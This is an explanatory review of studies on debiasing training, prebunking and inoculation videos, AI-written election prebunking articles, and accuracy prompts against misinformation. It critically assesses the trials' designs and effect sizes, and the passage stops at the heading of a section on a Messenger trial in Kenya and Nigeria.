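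Sellier and colleagues removed that cue. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its students the detective game as free training in managerial decisions. Before or after playing, the students worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day, although the engine had failed in several earlier races. One chart gave the temperatures at which the engine had failed, which showed no obvious pattern, and another gave the temperatures at which it had not failed. Only students who compared the charts could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

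Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a 19 per cent reduction. The original article printed 29 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures. Students who had played the training game six or seven weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played it within the previous 11 days.

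This is the best evidence that bias training transfers, but the students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing only the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, and found an even larger gap between the two groups.

A more serious problem is that racing was always the wrong choice, so students would have looked less biased if the game had simply made them more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although this did not explain the difference in their choices. They also gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, but not significantly more against it, which is odd for a game that teaches people to seek contrary evidence. A second case where the team should race would have helped distinguish better judgment from caution, as true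 posts do in a test of misinformation.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-minute lesson that included the same racing case. The participants were 71 experts who contribute to a European government's assessment of national risks and 118 master's students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias and a smaller bias blind spot immediately after the lesson, but the study had no untrained comparison group. People who became more willing to admit their biases were no more likely than others to show less confirmation bias. If that holds elsewhere, a campaign that persuades the public that "we are all biased" may not change how people weigh evidence.

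Morewedge co-authored all four of these training studies, so they are not independent. Wider reviews are less encouraging. Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and just one of those also tested a realistic decision in a new setting. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

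*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a control group. Every trial had flaws that might have distorted its results, or reported too little to rule them out. Because the review combines many kinds of lessons, its average doesn't disprove the larger effects of the games, but 0.26 is a safer figure for planning a new programme.

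#### What longer courses add

The most durable results come from a university course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American students, 113 of whom took a semester of critical thinking while the rest took other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule of reasoning with an easy example, such as a person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already spent on it. Students nearly always agreed that past effort was a bad reason to stay. For the rest of the semester they worked on the same rule in less obvious cases, mixed with problems about other rules, and the teacher reminded them what they had agreed. Each rule also had a slogan, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

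In one test, students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly some facts supported a conclusion. When the argument relied on money or effort already spent, the right answer was 1. Trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. The trained students still rated sound arguments about as highly as before, so they had not become sceptical of everything. Differences remained 16 months later for four of the five biases, though only 94 students took that test. The students had chosen their own courses, and all the tests had the same format. Even so, the results suggest that people need repeated practice in recognising when a rule applies, which is hard to provide in one video.

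Shorter lessons can also have lasting effects if they make the bias vivid. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a lesson on the tendency to see cause and effect where there is none. Instructors visited 40 Spanish schools and gave pupils a metal ring that supposedly improved physical and mental performance. Volunteers did a stretching exercise without the ring, then repeated it with the ring once they had warmed up. The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained how to test such a claim properly. Afterwards, pupils were better at judging whether a drug had helped a series of fictional patients, and the benefit persisted six months later.

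The trick with the ring was meant to overcome the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in other people but not in oneself. Pupils who had just been fooled would find it hard to claim that only other people can be fooled. The session took 90 minutes, and a social media platform would struggle to copy it without deceiving its users.

### Two trials closer to social media

List, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *Critical thinking and misinformation vulnerability*, tested bias training on 2,235 Colombian adults during the 2022 presidential election. They recruited many participants through Facebook, WhatsApp and other networks, but ran the trial as an online survey. One group learned from a personality test about their own biases and how these made them vulnerable to misinformation. Another watched a video in which people from different social groups got to know one another, saw recordings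 of their own earlier stereotyped remarks, and took them back. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged 19 headlines, so the main result concerns misinformation, not bias.

Telling people about their own biases made no significant difference. By the researchers' overall measure, 13.2 per cent of people in the control group considered the false headlines reliable, and the figure was 4.0 percentage points lower among those who watched the video. The video lowered trust in true headlines by 2.0 points, which could have been chance, but its effect on trust in non-political true headlines was significant. The video and the test together lowered trust in false headlines by 3.9 points and in true ones by 4.4. These results don't show that people became better at telling true headlines from false ones.

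Even the effect on false headlines is uncertain. The survey software didn't record people who gave up, but List and colleagues estimated that many more dropped out of the groups that had to watch a video without skipping ahead. Those who finished may have been more careful readers to begin with. When the researchers allowed for this, the range of possible effects was too wide to be informative, and they describe their results as suggestive.

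They also argue that scepticism towards all the headlines was desirable, because the true ones looked so much like the false ones that people should check both. This would be a good defence if the viewers had gone on to check, but the trial didn't measure whether they did. The dropout is a useful finding for anyone planning a campaign, because even people who had volunteered for a study, with the chance of a small prize, often didn't watch to the end.

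Hasan, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, used a much shorter lesson about cognitive distortions, psychotherapy's term for exaggerated, unrealistic and overly negative thoughts, such as "I'll never find love. I'm just not good enough for anyone." These are closer to cognitive bias than to misinformation, although the study used a clinical psychologist's opinion of each post as the standard of correct judgment.

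The 838 American participants used a simulated version of Twitter. The lesson was a text of under 250 words that described jumping to conclusions, exaggerating and thinking too rigidly. It did not say that such thoughts were harmful or ask anyone to stop sharing them. Participants then practised on 30 posts, estimating how likely each was to be distorted, without being told whether they were right. The researchers randomly assigned half to take the lesson before a separate set of posts that they could like or retweet, and half to take it afterwards. People who had already had the lesson engaged much less with distorted posts:

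| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted posts liked | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| Distorted posts retweeted | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Undistorted posts liked | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| Undistorted posts retweeted | 20.4% | 19.3% |

Engagement with undistorted posts hardly changed, so the lesson did not just make people less active. It worked about equally well for people with more and fewer symptoms of depression. However, heavy Twitter users, whom a campaign on the platform would reach most often, were worse at recognising distorted posts.

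The researchers measured the effect immediately, on posts from the same collection as the practice posts, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the effect transfers or how long it lasts. Fewer likes may also not always be an improvement, because a person who likes "I'll never find love" may be comforting a friend. Hasan and colleagues mention that such posts can connect people who support one another. Participants also learned to spot distortions in other people's posts, which doesn't necessarily help them notice their own.

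### Fitting training into a feed

A user could read Hasan and colleagues' text in about a minute, but their participants also judged 30 posts for practice, and the whole experiment took 26 minutes on average. Yoon and colleagues' five-minute lesson would also be long for a feed. One simple rule with one example could fit, perhaps in the form of Bishop and colleagues' slogans. A platform could repeat it in different settings over several weeks, as Bishop and colleagues' course did. Korteling and colleagues' review gives some support for repetition, since in several experiments people who played a game twice kept more of the benefit for certain biases. Nobody in these studies tried repeating material as short as a social media post.

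Another option is to put help on the page where people make a judgment, so they have less to remember. *CommSense* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser plugin meant to counter anchoring by online comments, in which the first few comments people read influence how they interpret the rest. The plugin gives an overview of the topics before people start reading, prompts them to reflect, and helps them collect evidence on both sides. In a hotel-booking exercise with 24 people, those who used it were more aware of bias and gave fuller reasons for their judgments than those with an ordinary display. The trial was very small, and people who are more aware of anchoring are not necessarily less affected by it.

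None of the trials described here trained people on a live platform and then measured a classic bias, such as anchoring or overconfidence, in their behavior there. The evidence that training reduces bias itself therefore comes from laboratories, classrooms and online surveys, mostly with people who had agreed to pay attention. A live trial looks feasible. A platform could show short lessons on confirmation bias to a random half of its users for a month. Some weeks later, without mentioning the lessons, it could invite both halves to judge equally well-supported posts for and against their own views, and compare how evenly each group treated the two sides.

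## Warning people about manipulation before they meet it

Prebunking warns people in advance about other people's attempts to mislead them. Bias training instead asks them to look for faults in their own thinking, which they have little reason to do because people tend to think they are less biased than others (the "bias blind spot"). Google and its partners have shown prebunking warnings to more than 100 million people, mostly as short video ads. Trials of prebunking measure how people handle misinformation and manipulative posts, but none directly measures a cognitive bias.

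### How inoculation is supposed to work

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A vaccine can contain a virus too weak to make people ill but strong enough to make the body build defences. McGuire's inoculation theory holds that hearing a weakened argument against a belief can similarly help people defend it. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, the weakened argument should make a person think critically without changing their view, which then helps them resist a stronger version.

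An inoculation message has two parts, a forewarning and a refutation. The forewarning tells people that someone will try to change their minds and might succeed. In theory, this threat motivates them to defend themselves. The refutation shows them how by presenting a weakened form of the misleading argument and rebutting it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested an inoculation message about climate change. Participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Among people who had no warning, the average estimate of the share of experts who agree that humans are the cause fell from 84 to 80 per cent. Among those who read the inoculation message first, it rose from 85 to 92 per cent, so the message more than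 offset the petition's effect.

The comparison with vaccines is loose. Maertens and colleagues point out that psychological inoculation generally protects people less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner. But it can also help people who have already met the false claim, which is useful in a public campaign because the organisers can't know what each viewer has already seen.

### One claim or a general technique

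The climate message protects people against one false claim. Its writer has to know the claim in advance, find the facts that refute it, and start again when a new rumour appears. More recently, many researchers have warned people about manipulation techniques instead, because the same techniques turn up in misinformation on many subjects. A lesson on scapegoating could help people recognise it in a post that blames refugees for a housing shortage or one that blames teenagers for failing shops.

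Warning about techniques also lets the organisers avoid ruling on disputed facts. In the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek says his team's videos "make no claims about what is true or a fact". This appeals to a company or government that wants to avoid accusations of taking sides. But a post can use one of these techniques and still be true, like the warning about the failing dam, or use none of them and be false.

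Technique lessons may also be weaker than warnings about specific content, which had larger effects in a pooled analysis of earlier research cited by Maertens and colleagues. *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* reports no significant difference between videos that rebutted false facts, videos that exposed rhetorical tricks, and videos that did both. The scripts were short, though, and viewers may have found them hard to tell apart.

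In games, people practise the techniques themselves. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested a game called Bad Vaxx on 2,326 Americans. Players met four characters who spread vaccine misinformation, including a fake expert and a conspiracy theorist, and either fought them or became their apprentice. Across three experiments, both versions made players rate manipulative posts as more manipulative and did not significantly change how they rated other posts. Despite the paper's title, players' willingness to share misinformation did not fall significantly in any single experiment. In the largest, their sharing choices improved mainly because they became more willing to share non-manipulative posts.

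### One video and its test

Games take time, so most campaigns on social media use videos. Psychologists at Cambridge and Bristol made five with Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online threats. Each lasts about 90 seconds. The one on false dichotomies follows the same sequence as the others:

1. It warns viewers that they may meet an attempt to manipulate them.
2. It explains the technique and how to resist it. A false dichotomy presents two options as if there were no others, so that rejecting one seems to commit a person to the other.
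3. It gives a harmless example, in this case from *Star Wars*, where one character tells another that "Only a Sith deals in absolutes". (The Sith are the villains.) The makers chose humorous, fictional examples so that no political group would feel under attack.

A test question might then show the viewer the sentence "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." A viewer who understood the lesson should notice that a person can be neither.

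Of the five videos, the one on false dichotomies comes closest to bias training, because it teaches a rule of reasoning. But the test measures whether viewers can spot a false dichotomy in someone else's sentence, so a person could pass it and still think in false dichotomies.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues first tested the videos in online experiments, each with nearly 1,100 Americans (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Half watched one of the inoculation videos and half a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, each shown at random in either a manipulative or a neutral version on the same topic. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better those who saw an inoculation video distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones than the others did.

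| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The benefit is smaller for tasks that are less like the lesson. Viewers became much better at naming the technique but only a little better at choosing what to share, and the sharing question measured only what they intended to do. The team found similar results for emotional language when it repeated that experiment a year later, and changing the order of the questions made no real difference.

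### The YouTube and Instagram trials

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube ads for about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. Viewers could skip the ad after five seconds, and about 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube offered a random 30 per cent of these people a single question, asking them to choose the technique in a headline from four options. A similar comparison group answered the same questions without having seen a video.

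The team estimated from 22,632 answers that the videos improved recognition by about 5 per cent on average. This effect fell just short of the minimum that the team had set in advance as worth detecting. The false dichotomies video worked better than the one on emotional language, and viewers were no better than the comparison group at recognising emotional language in a headline about an airline's "heartwarming" treatment of its passengers. The videos were cheap to show, at about five cents for each view of 30 seconds or more.

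Even this modest gain may be an overestimate, because the people who answered after watching had chosen not to skip the ad, while the comparison group had faced no such choice. Every headline in the test also contained a manipulation technique, so part of the gain could come from greater suspicion of headlines in general.

An Instagram trial, reported in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), produced a much larger figure. The researchers made a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation, with the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its weakened example. In February 2025 the ad reached 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. One to ten days later, the researchers used Instagram's poll feature to ask which technique another headline used. They received 403 answers from people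 who had watched the ad and 403 from a control group. Of those who had watched, 59.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4 and 44.0 per cent, a gap of about the same size.

There are several reasons to doubt that the ad caused the whole difference.

Instagram's advertising tools do not allow true random assignment, so the researchers assigned people by birth month. Those born in April, July or October formed the control group. This is a sensible substitute, since people born in April are unlikely to differ much from people born in June. But in the group shown the ad, the researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of it, or about nine and a half seconds. That was 45,285 people, 12 per cent of those the ad had reached. The control group was not filtered this way, so the comparison lost most of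 the fairness that assignment by birth month had given it.

Only about 1 per cent of those who had watched the ad, and a third of 1 per cent of the control group, answered the poll. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the low response should not favour either group, because people in both chose freely whether to answer. But the difference in response rates suggests that the people who had watched the ad were more engaged to begin with. They were also about three times as likely as the control group to click a link to learn more, which could reflect either the ad's effect or the kind of person who watches an ad.

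The question was crude because Instagram allows only one question with two options. People had to choose between "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", so guessing would have produced 50 per cent correct answers. The control group did worse than that, so something about the headline or the labels probably led people to the wrong answer. The ad may have taught viewers to recognise manipulation, or only made one of the labels more familiar.

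The follow-up also has problems. It drew 244 answers from people who had watched the ad and 432 from the control group, and probably few of them had answered the first time. Both groups scored about six points higher than in February. The control group had not seen the ad, so its higher score probably came from a change in who answered.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say they saw little point in testing people who hadn't watched the ad, and they describe their design as closer to a best case than to an estimate for everyone. If the ad raised recognition by 21 points among the 12 per cent who watched half of it and had no effect on the rest, the average gain among everyone it reached was about 2.6 points.

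### Using the lesson without a question

In both trials, a question told people to look for manipulation. Nobody scrolling through a feed gets that hint. Wang and colleagues, whose simulated feed appeared earlier, tested whether people would use the lesson unprompted. They took the emotional language video from the YouTube trial and made people watch it partway through the feed, with no option to skip. Control participants watched a video about bananas, freezer burn or curling. Four experiments, with 3,832 people in all, differed mainly in what came after the video:

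| Posts after the video | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|
| 80 real tweets | None found |
| 60 real tweets | None found |
| 60 invented posts, using five manipulation techniques or none | None found |
| 27 invented posts, using emotional language or no technique | Fell by 0.16 standard deviations |

The results with real tweets may not show whether the video worked, because Wang and colleagues chose the tweets by how much positive or negative emotion they contained, not by whether they were manipulative. A viewer who had learned the lesson perfectly might have gone on sharing honest tweets about happy or terrible events, and the researchers would have recorded no effect.

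That objection does not apply to the third experiment. Its emotional posts came from Roozenbeek and colleagues' own materials, which experts had reviewed as examples of manipulation. People who watched the video still shared these posts as often as the control group did, and the statistical evidence was about 50 to one in favour of no effect over a reduction. When emotional manipulation was the only technique in the feed, the video reduced sharing by nearly as much as in the original laboratory experiment, so scrolling itself didn't seem to stop the video from working. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other content distracted people from the lesson, or that a run of clear examples helps people remember it.

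Van der Linden and colleagues reply that people may not behave in a simulated feed as they would when an ad appears on a real platform. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and they consider a simulated feed an easy test because participants have to watch the whole video and see the posts immediately afterwards. If the lesson fails under those conditions, it is unlikely to work on someone who can skip the video and is distracted by a real feed.

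Other evidence from simulated platforms is more favourable. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain and found that inoculation reduced engagement with the posts. Wang and colleagues argue that a simulation that shows one post at a time can still reveal its purpose, since participants can tell that they should apply the lesson to whatever is on the screen.

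Van der Linden and colleagues accept that recognising a manipulation technique is only the first step in resisting it, and Wang and colleagues do not dispute that the videos help people recognise techniques when asked to. They disagree about how much this recognition matters. So far there is little sign that it changes what people share on a real platform. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports two field studies on X that also found no clear effect.

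### Decay and booster doses

A lesson may still help people a month later if they remember it, but memory fades. Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how quickly. The climate message had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of the Bad News game fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant.

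According to the paper's abstract, the effects of videos can last a month, but according to its discussion, they stopped being significant within two weeks unless people had a booster. In the last experiment, which had 2,220 participants, a short video on emotional language still had an effect of 0.23 after 29 days, compared with about 0.30 immediately after viewing across all the video experiments. The effects can therefore last a month, but a campaign should not count on it.

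The same experiment compared three booster videos, which different groups watched about nine days after the first video. One repeated the original, another reminded people of the threat from misinformation without explaining the technique again, and the third explained the technique again without mentioning the threat. After 29 days the effects were 0.25 for the repeat, 0.26 for the threat reminder and 0.44 for the explanation. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the explanation's advantage may be smaller than it appears. The threat reminder was meant to make people more motivated to resist misinformation, but it did not.

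Across the experiments, how much of the lesson people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. This doesn't fit well with McGuire's theory, which gives a central role to threat as a source of motivation. Maertens and colleagues conclude that motivation helps mainly by making people learn and remember the content. For a campaign on a tight budget, this suggests using the second ad to explain the technique again instead of repeating that misinformation is dangerous. Adding a quiz may also help, because taking a test seemed to strengthen memory of the lesson.

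These results also make the Instagram follow-up harder to believe. In controlled experiments, the effect of a whole video shrinks within a month, but the gap between the groups on Instagram did not shrink in five months, even though most viewers had seen only part of a 19-second ad. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a short lesson on one technique is easier to remember. A simpler explanation is that people who watch ads about manipulation were already better at answering the question, since that difference would not fade.

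### The European campaigns

Google began using these methods on a large scale in 2022, with a campaign in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic about hostile claims against Ukrainian refugees. It ran another in Germany in 2023. The biggest campaign came before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, ran it with Google and Jigsaw and describes it in *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*.

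The campaign used three 50-second cartoons in which a detective looks for clues to manipulation. They covered scapegoating, personal discrediting and decontextualisation (presenting information out of context). The videos did not mention the elections. Ads ran on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland, aimed mainly at people aged 45 and over, and reached more than 120 million people.

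Some YouTube viewers answered one question about a video's manipulation technique within 48 hours of seeing it. Across 304,565 respondents in four countries, those who had seen a video did 1.53 per cent better on average than those who had not. The video about discrediting had no effect in Germany or Poland, and the video about scapegoating had no effect in Poland.

Moonshot also says that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation. It multiplied each video's improvement by its number of viewers, so a 2 per cent improvement among a million viewers counted as 20,000 people, and then added the totals for the three videos. Because the videos reached much the same audience, someone who learned from two of them was counted twice. Learning here means being able to answer a multiple-choice question up to two days later.

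A survey after the elections gives a fuller picture. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. A control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Participants then judged pairs of items such as "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" and a plain statistic about how many people have a shopping addiction. (Each participant saw only one item from each pair.)

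The 50-second videos made people slightly better at telling manipulative items from neutral ones, by 0.08 standard deviations for scapegoating and 0.10 for decontextualisation. People did not become significantly more suspicious of the neutral items, which is reassuring given the dispute about distrust. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, including one that came after the video, so the results apply to attentive viewers.

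Biddlestone and colleagues also tested 20-second versions in France, Germany and Italy. The ones on scapegoating and decontextualisation did not significantly improve people's ability to tell which items were manipulative, though they did help people name the technique. Moonshot still sees a case for short videos, because YouTube can run them as ads that viewers cannot skip. Advertisers therefore have to weigh how much better a longer video teaches against how many people will skip it.

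The benefits also differed by education. By Moonshot's figures, the scapegoating video improved discernment by 3.7 per cent among people with more education and 0.6 per cent among those with less. Even if it reached everyone, a campaign with the same pattern could help least the people who have the fewest other ways to learn about manipulation.

### Warnings written by AI

Videos about manipulation techniques can run for years, but a warning about a particular rumour has to be ready before most people hear it. In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis publicised a joint project with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that tried to use AI to write such warnings faster. The experiment took place before the American election of 2024.

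In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a persuasive article promoting an election rumour, along with official answers to common questions about election security. They asked it to write an inoculation article and revised their instructions until the result needed no editing. They then used the same instructions for all five rumours in the experiment. An inoculation article has to state the false claim clearly enough for readers to understand it without persuading them to believe it. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, it took many attempts to get the model to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

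The participants were 4,293 registered voters. Some read an AI-written warning about one rumour, such as the claim that voter fraud had changed election results, while the rest read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour. The researchers adapted the rumour articles from ones published by the right-wing site Breitbart (Savat, 2026, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*).

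Without a warning, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, while with a warning it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. The warnings therefore stopped people from becoming more convinced but barely weakened their existing beliefs. A smaller effect remained a week later, and the warnings worked about as well for Republicans as for Democrats.

The warnings did less for confidence in the election. Trust in the national vote count fell in both groups, from 6.62 to 6.25 without a warning and from 6.69 to 6.52 with one. After a week, only the effect on belief in the rumour was still significant in Linegar and colleagues' 2024 analysis, although Caltech describes this protection as still measurable.

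Articles that people had helped to refine were no more effective than those the model wrote alone. But experts had spent time perfecting the model's instructions, so the method saves work by having them do this once instead of for every rumour.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with a chatbot that readers could ask questions, among 5,432 voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. Both reduced belief in rumours, and the effect remained when the researchers surveyed people again after the vote. The articles worked about as well as the chatbot and cost much less. However, only a tenth of participants were in the article condition, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

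AI makes it practical again to warn people about individual claims, but someone has to decide which rumours are false and which official source the model should use, a problem the technique videos avoided. Voters who distrust election officials may not accept either decision. The format is another obstacle, because participants read a whole article or held a conversation as part of a survey. The team is now exploring social media posts and videos, which would have to compete for attention with the rest of the feed.

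## Prompting people to pause and consider accuracy

Accuracy prompts are based on the assumption that many people could recognise misinformation but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share it, whereas prebunking is based on the assumption that people share it because they don't recognise it. With a prompt, someone might be asked whether one unrelated headline is accurate, in the hope that they keep the question in mind for the next few posts. Most trials of prompts measure how people share misinformation, not cognitive bias.

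### Why people share headlines they don't believe

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media. Half were true and half false, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and another said whether they would consider sharing it.

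People who judged the accuracy of headlines accepted true ones 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Whether a headline suited their politics made a difference of 10 points. When people decided what to share, truth made a difference of 6 points and political fit made a difference of 19. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan carrying suicide vests. Among Republicans, 16 per cent rated it accurate, but 51 per cent would consider sharing it.

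When Pennycook and colleagues asked another group what mattered in deciding what to share, accuracy came well ahead of politics, humour and interest. This counts against an obvious explanation, that people care more about their side than about the truth. Pennycook and colleagues therefore proposed the inattention account, in which people value accuracy but the feed draws their attention to other motives, such as pleasing friends or showing which side they are on. Likes appear beside every post, and news is mixed with cat videos and family photos, where accuracy hardly matters.

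People may overstate how much they care about accuracy when a researcher asks. Survey questions may also exaggerate the gap between belief and sharing, because they often ask whether a claim is accurate "to the best of your knowledge" but only whether a person would "consider" sharing it. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) found that the wording changed how well people's answers about sharing, but not their answers about accuracy, separated true claims from false ones.

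### Sharing as a weighted sum

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, set out the inattention account as a formula. In a version with only three considerations, the appeal of sharing a post is:

*U* = −*a*₁*b*₁*F* + *a*₂*b*₂*P* + *a*₃*b*₃*H*

Here *F* is 1 if the post is false and 0 if it is true. *P* is 1 if the post suits the person's politics, and *H* is 1 if it is funny. The *b* weights are preferences. They measure how much the person cares about each consideration, and they change slowly if at all. The *a* weights are attention, and each is 1 if the person is thinking about that consideration and 0 if not. The higher *U* is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

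Nobody can think about everything at once, so suppose a reader can consider only two things at a time. She cares most about accuracy (*b*₁ = 5), then politics (*b*₂ = 3), then humour (*b*₃ = 2). She sees a false story that is funny and suits her politics. If she is thinking about politics and humour, *U* is 3 + 2, or 5, and she probably shares it. An accuracy prompt changes *a*₁ from 0 to 1, and she stops thinking about humour. Her preferences haven't changed, but *U* is now −5 + 3, or −2, so she probably doesn't share the story.

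The formula also shows the limits of a prompt. A reader can only judge whether a post seems false, so in practice *F* has to represent whether she thinks it is false. If she believes the story, *F* is 0, and the accuracy term is 0 whether or not she thinks about it, so the prompt gives her no reason not to share the story. If she wrongly disbelieves a true story, *F* is 1 and the prompt discourages her from sharing it. The prompt also has no effect on someone who doesn't mind spreading falsehoods, because that person's *b*₁ is 0.

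The evidence fits this reasoning fairly well. In three of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated least plausible. Prompted participants also did not rate accurate sharing as more important than others did, which suggests that the prompt changed their attention and not their preferences. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) found that Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true.

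#### How much sharing is due to inattention

Pennycook and colleagues tried to estimate how much false sharing a prompt could prevent. They asked some participants to rate the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, and compared them with people who only made the sharing decision. Of every 100 false headlines that people would otherwise have shared:

- 51 went unshared once people had to rate them, which the researchers attribute to inattention.
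- 33 were headlines that people rated accurate and still shared.
- 16 were headlines that people rated inaccurate and shared anyway.

The first figure could be too high. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may decline to share it to avoid looking dishonest, and the calculation would count that as inattention. The researchers also devised this analysis after running the experiment. Still, if the split is roughly right, people would share about half as many false headlines even with a prompt on every post.

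People need knowledge or skill to judge the 33 headlines they believed, and a prompt supplies neither. But people may have the skill and not think to use it. This could explain why the video in the Cornell and MIT experiments improved discernment only when people also saw an accuracy prompt.

### What people say they would share

The largest body of evidence comes from surveys. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments that their group ran on Americans between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines by 10 per cent, a drop of about 0.03 from 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Intentions to share true headlines did not change significantly.

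Pennycook and Rand also describe this as a 72 per cent increase in sharing discernment. Both figures are correct, but the percentage sounds much more impressive because the starting point was so low. Without a prompt, people were only about 0.05 more willing to share true headlines than false ones, so adding about 0.04 to that gap is a large percentage increase even though what people share changes only slightly.

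The researchers included every experiment, so they could not leave out failures. However, all 20 came from one group, a weakness Stafford also found in the evidence for inoculation. Pennycook and Rand argue that independent replications add less for online studies, where the laboratory makes no difference. But another team might choose different headlines, and the dispute over the Bad News game showed how much that choice can matter.

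The effect also depended on whether people were paying attention. In the eight experiments that checked, about a third of participants failed most of the attention checks, and the pooled analysis found no significant effect on them. This comparison is less reliable than a randomized one because the checks came after the prompt, which could have affected who passed. Still, prompts may work less well on social media, where people are probably more distracted than in a paid survey.

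Survey participants also see far more false headlines than most users do, often as many false ones as true ones. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) tested whether prompts still work when misinformation is rare and found a small, immediate improvement.

Irrational Labs, a behavioural design consultancy, summarises a survey experiment in which Epstein and colleagues compared accuracy prompts with 9,070 participants. The most effective prompt asked people to judge the accuracy of several headlines and told them whether they were right. Asking about one headline, offering simple tips, or asking how much accurate sharing mattered to them also helped. Telling people that most others valued accuracy did not significantly help on its own. Pennycook and Rand suggest that such messages make people think about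 their social standing as well as about accuracy.

A prompt can also identify the kind of content to doubt. *Good news or bad news?* (2025) describes one that warned high-school students that positive content was more likely to be misinformation. It reduced their willingness to share false items and, slightly, true ones. Its designers consider this trade-off acceptable because misinformation does more harm. But the warning is closer to prebunking than to a neutral reminder, and it could teach people to distrust good news that is true.

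Political bias is the closest most of these trials come to measuring a cognitive bias. Pennycook and colleagues found that prompts improved discernment more for headlines that suited a person's politics than for those that didn't. People were already more willing to share headlines that suited their politics, so there was more sharing to prevent. The result doesn't show that they weighed evidence for the two sides more evenly.

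#### The Messenger trial in Kenya and Nigeria

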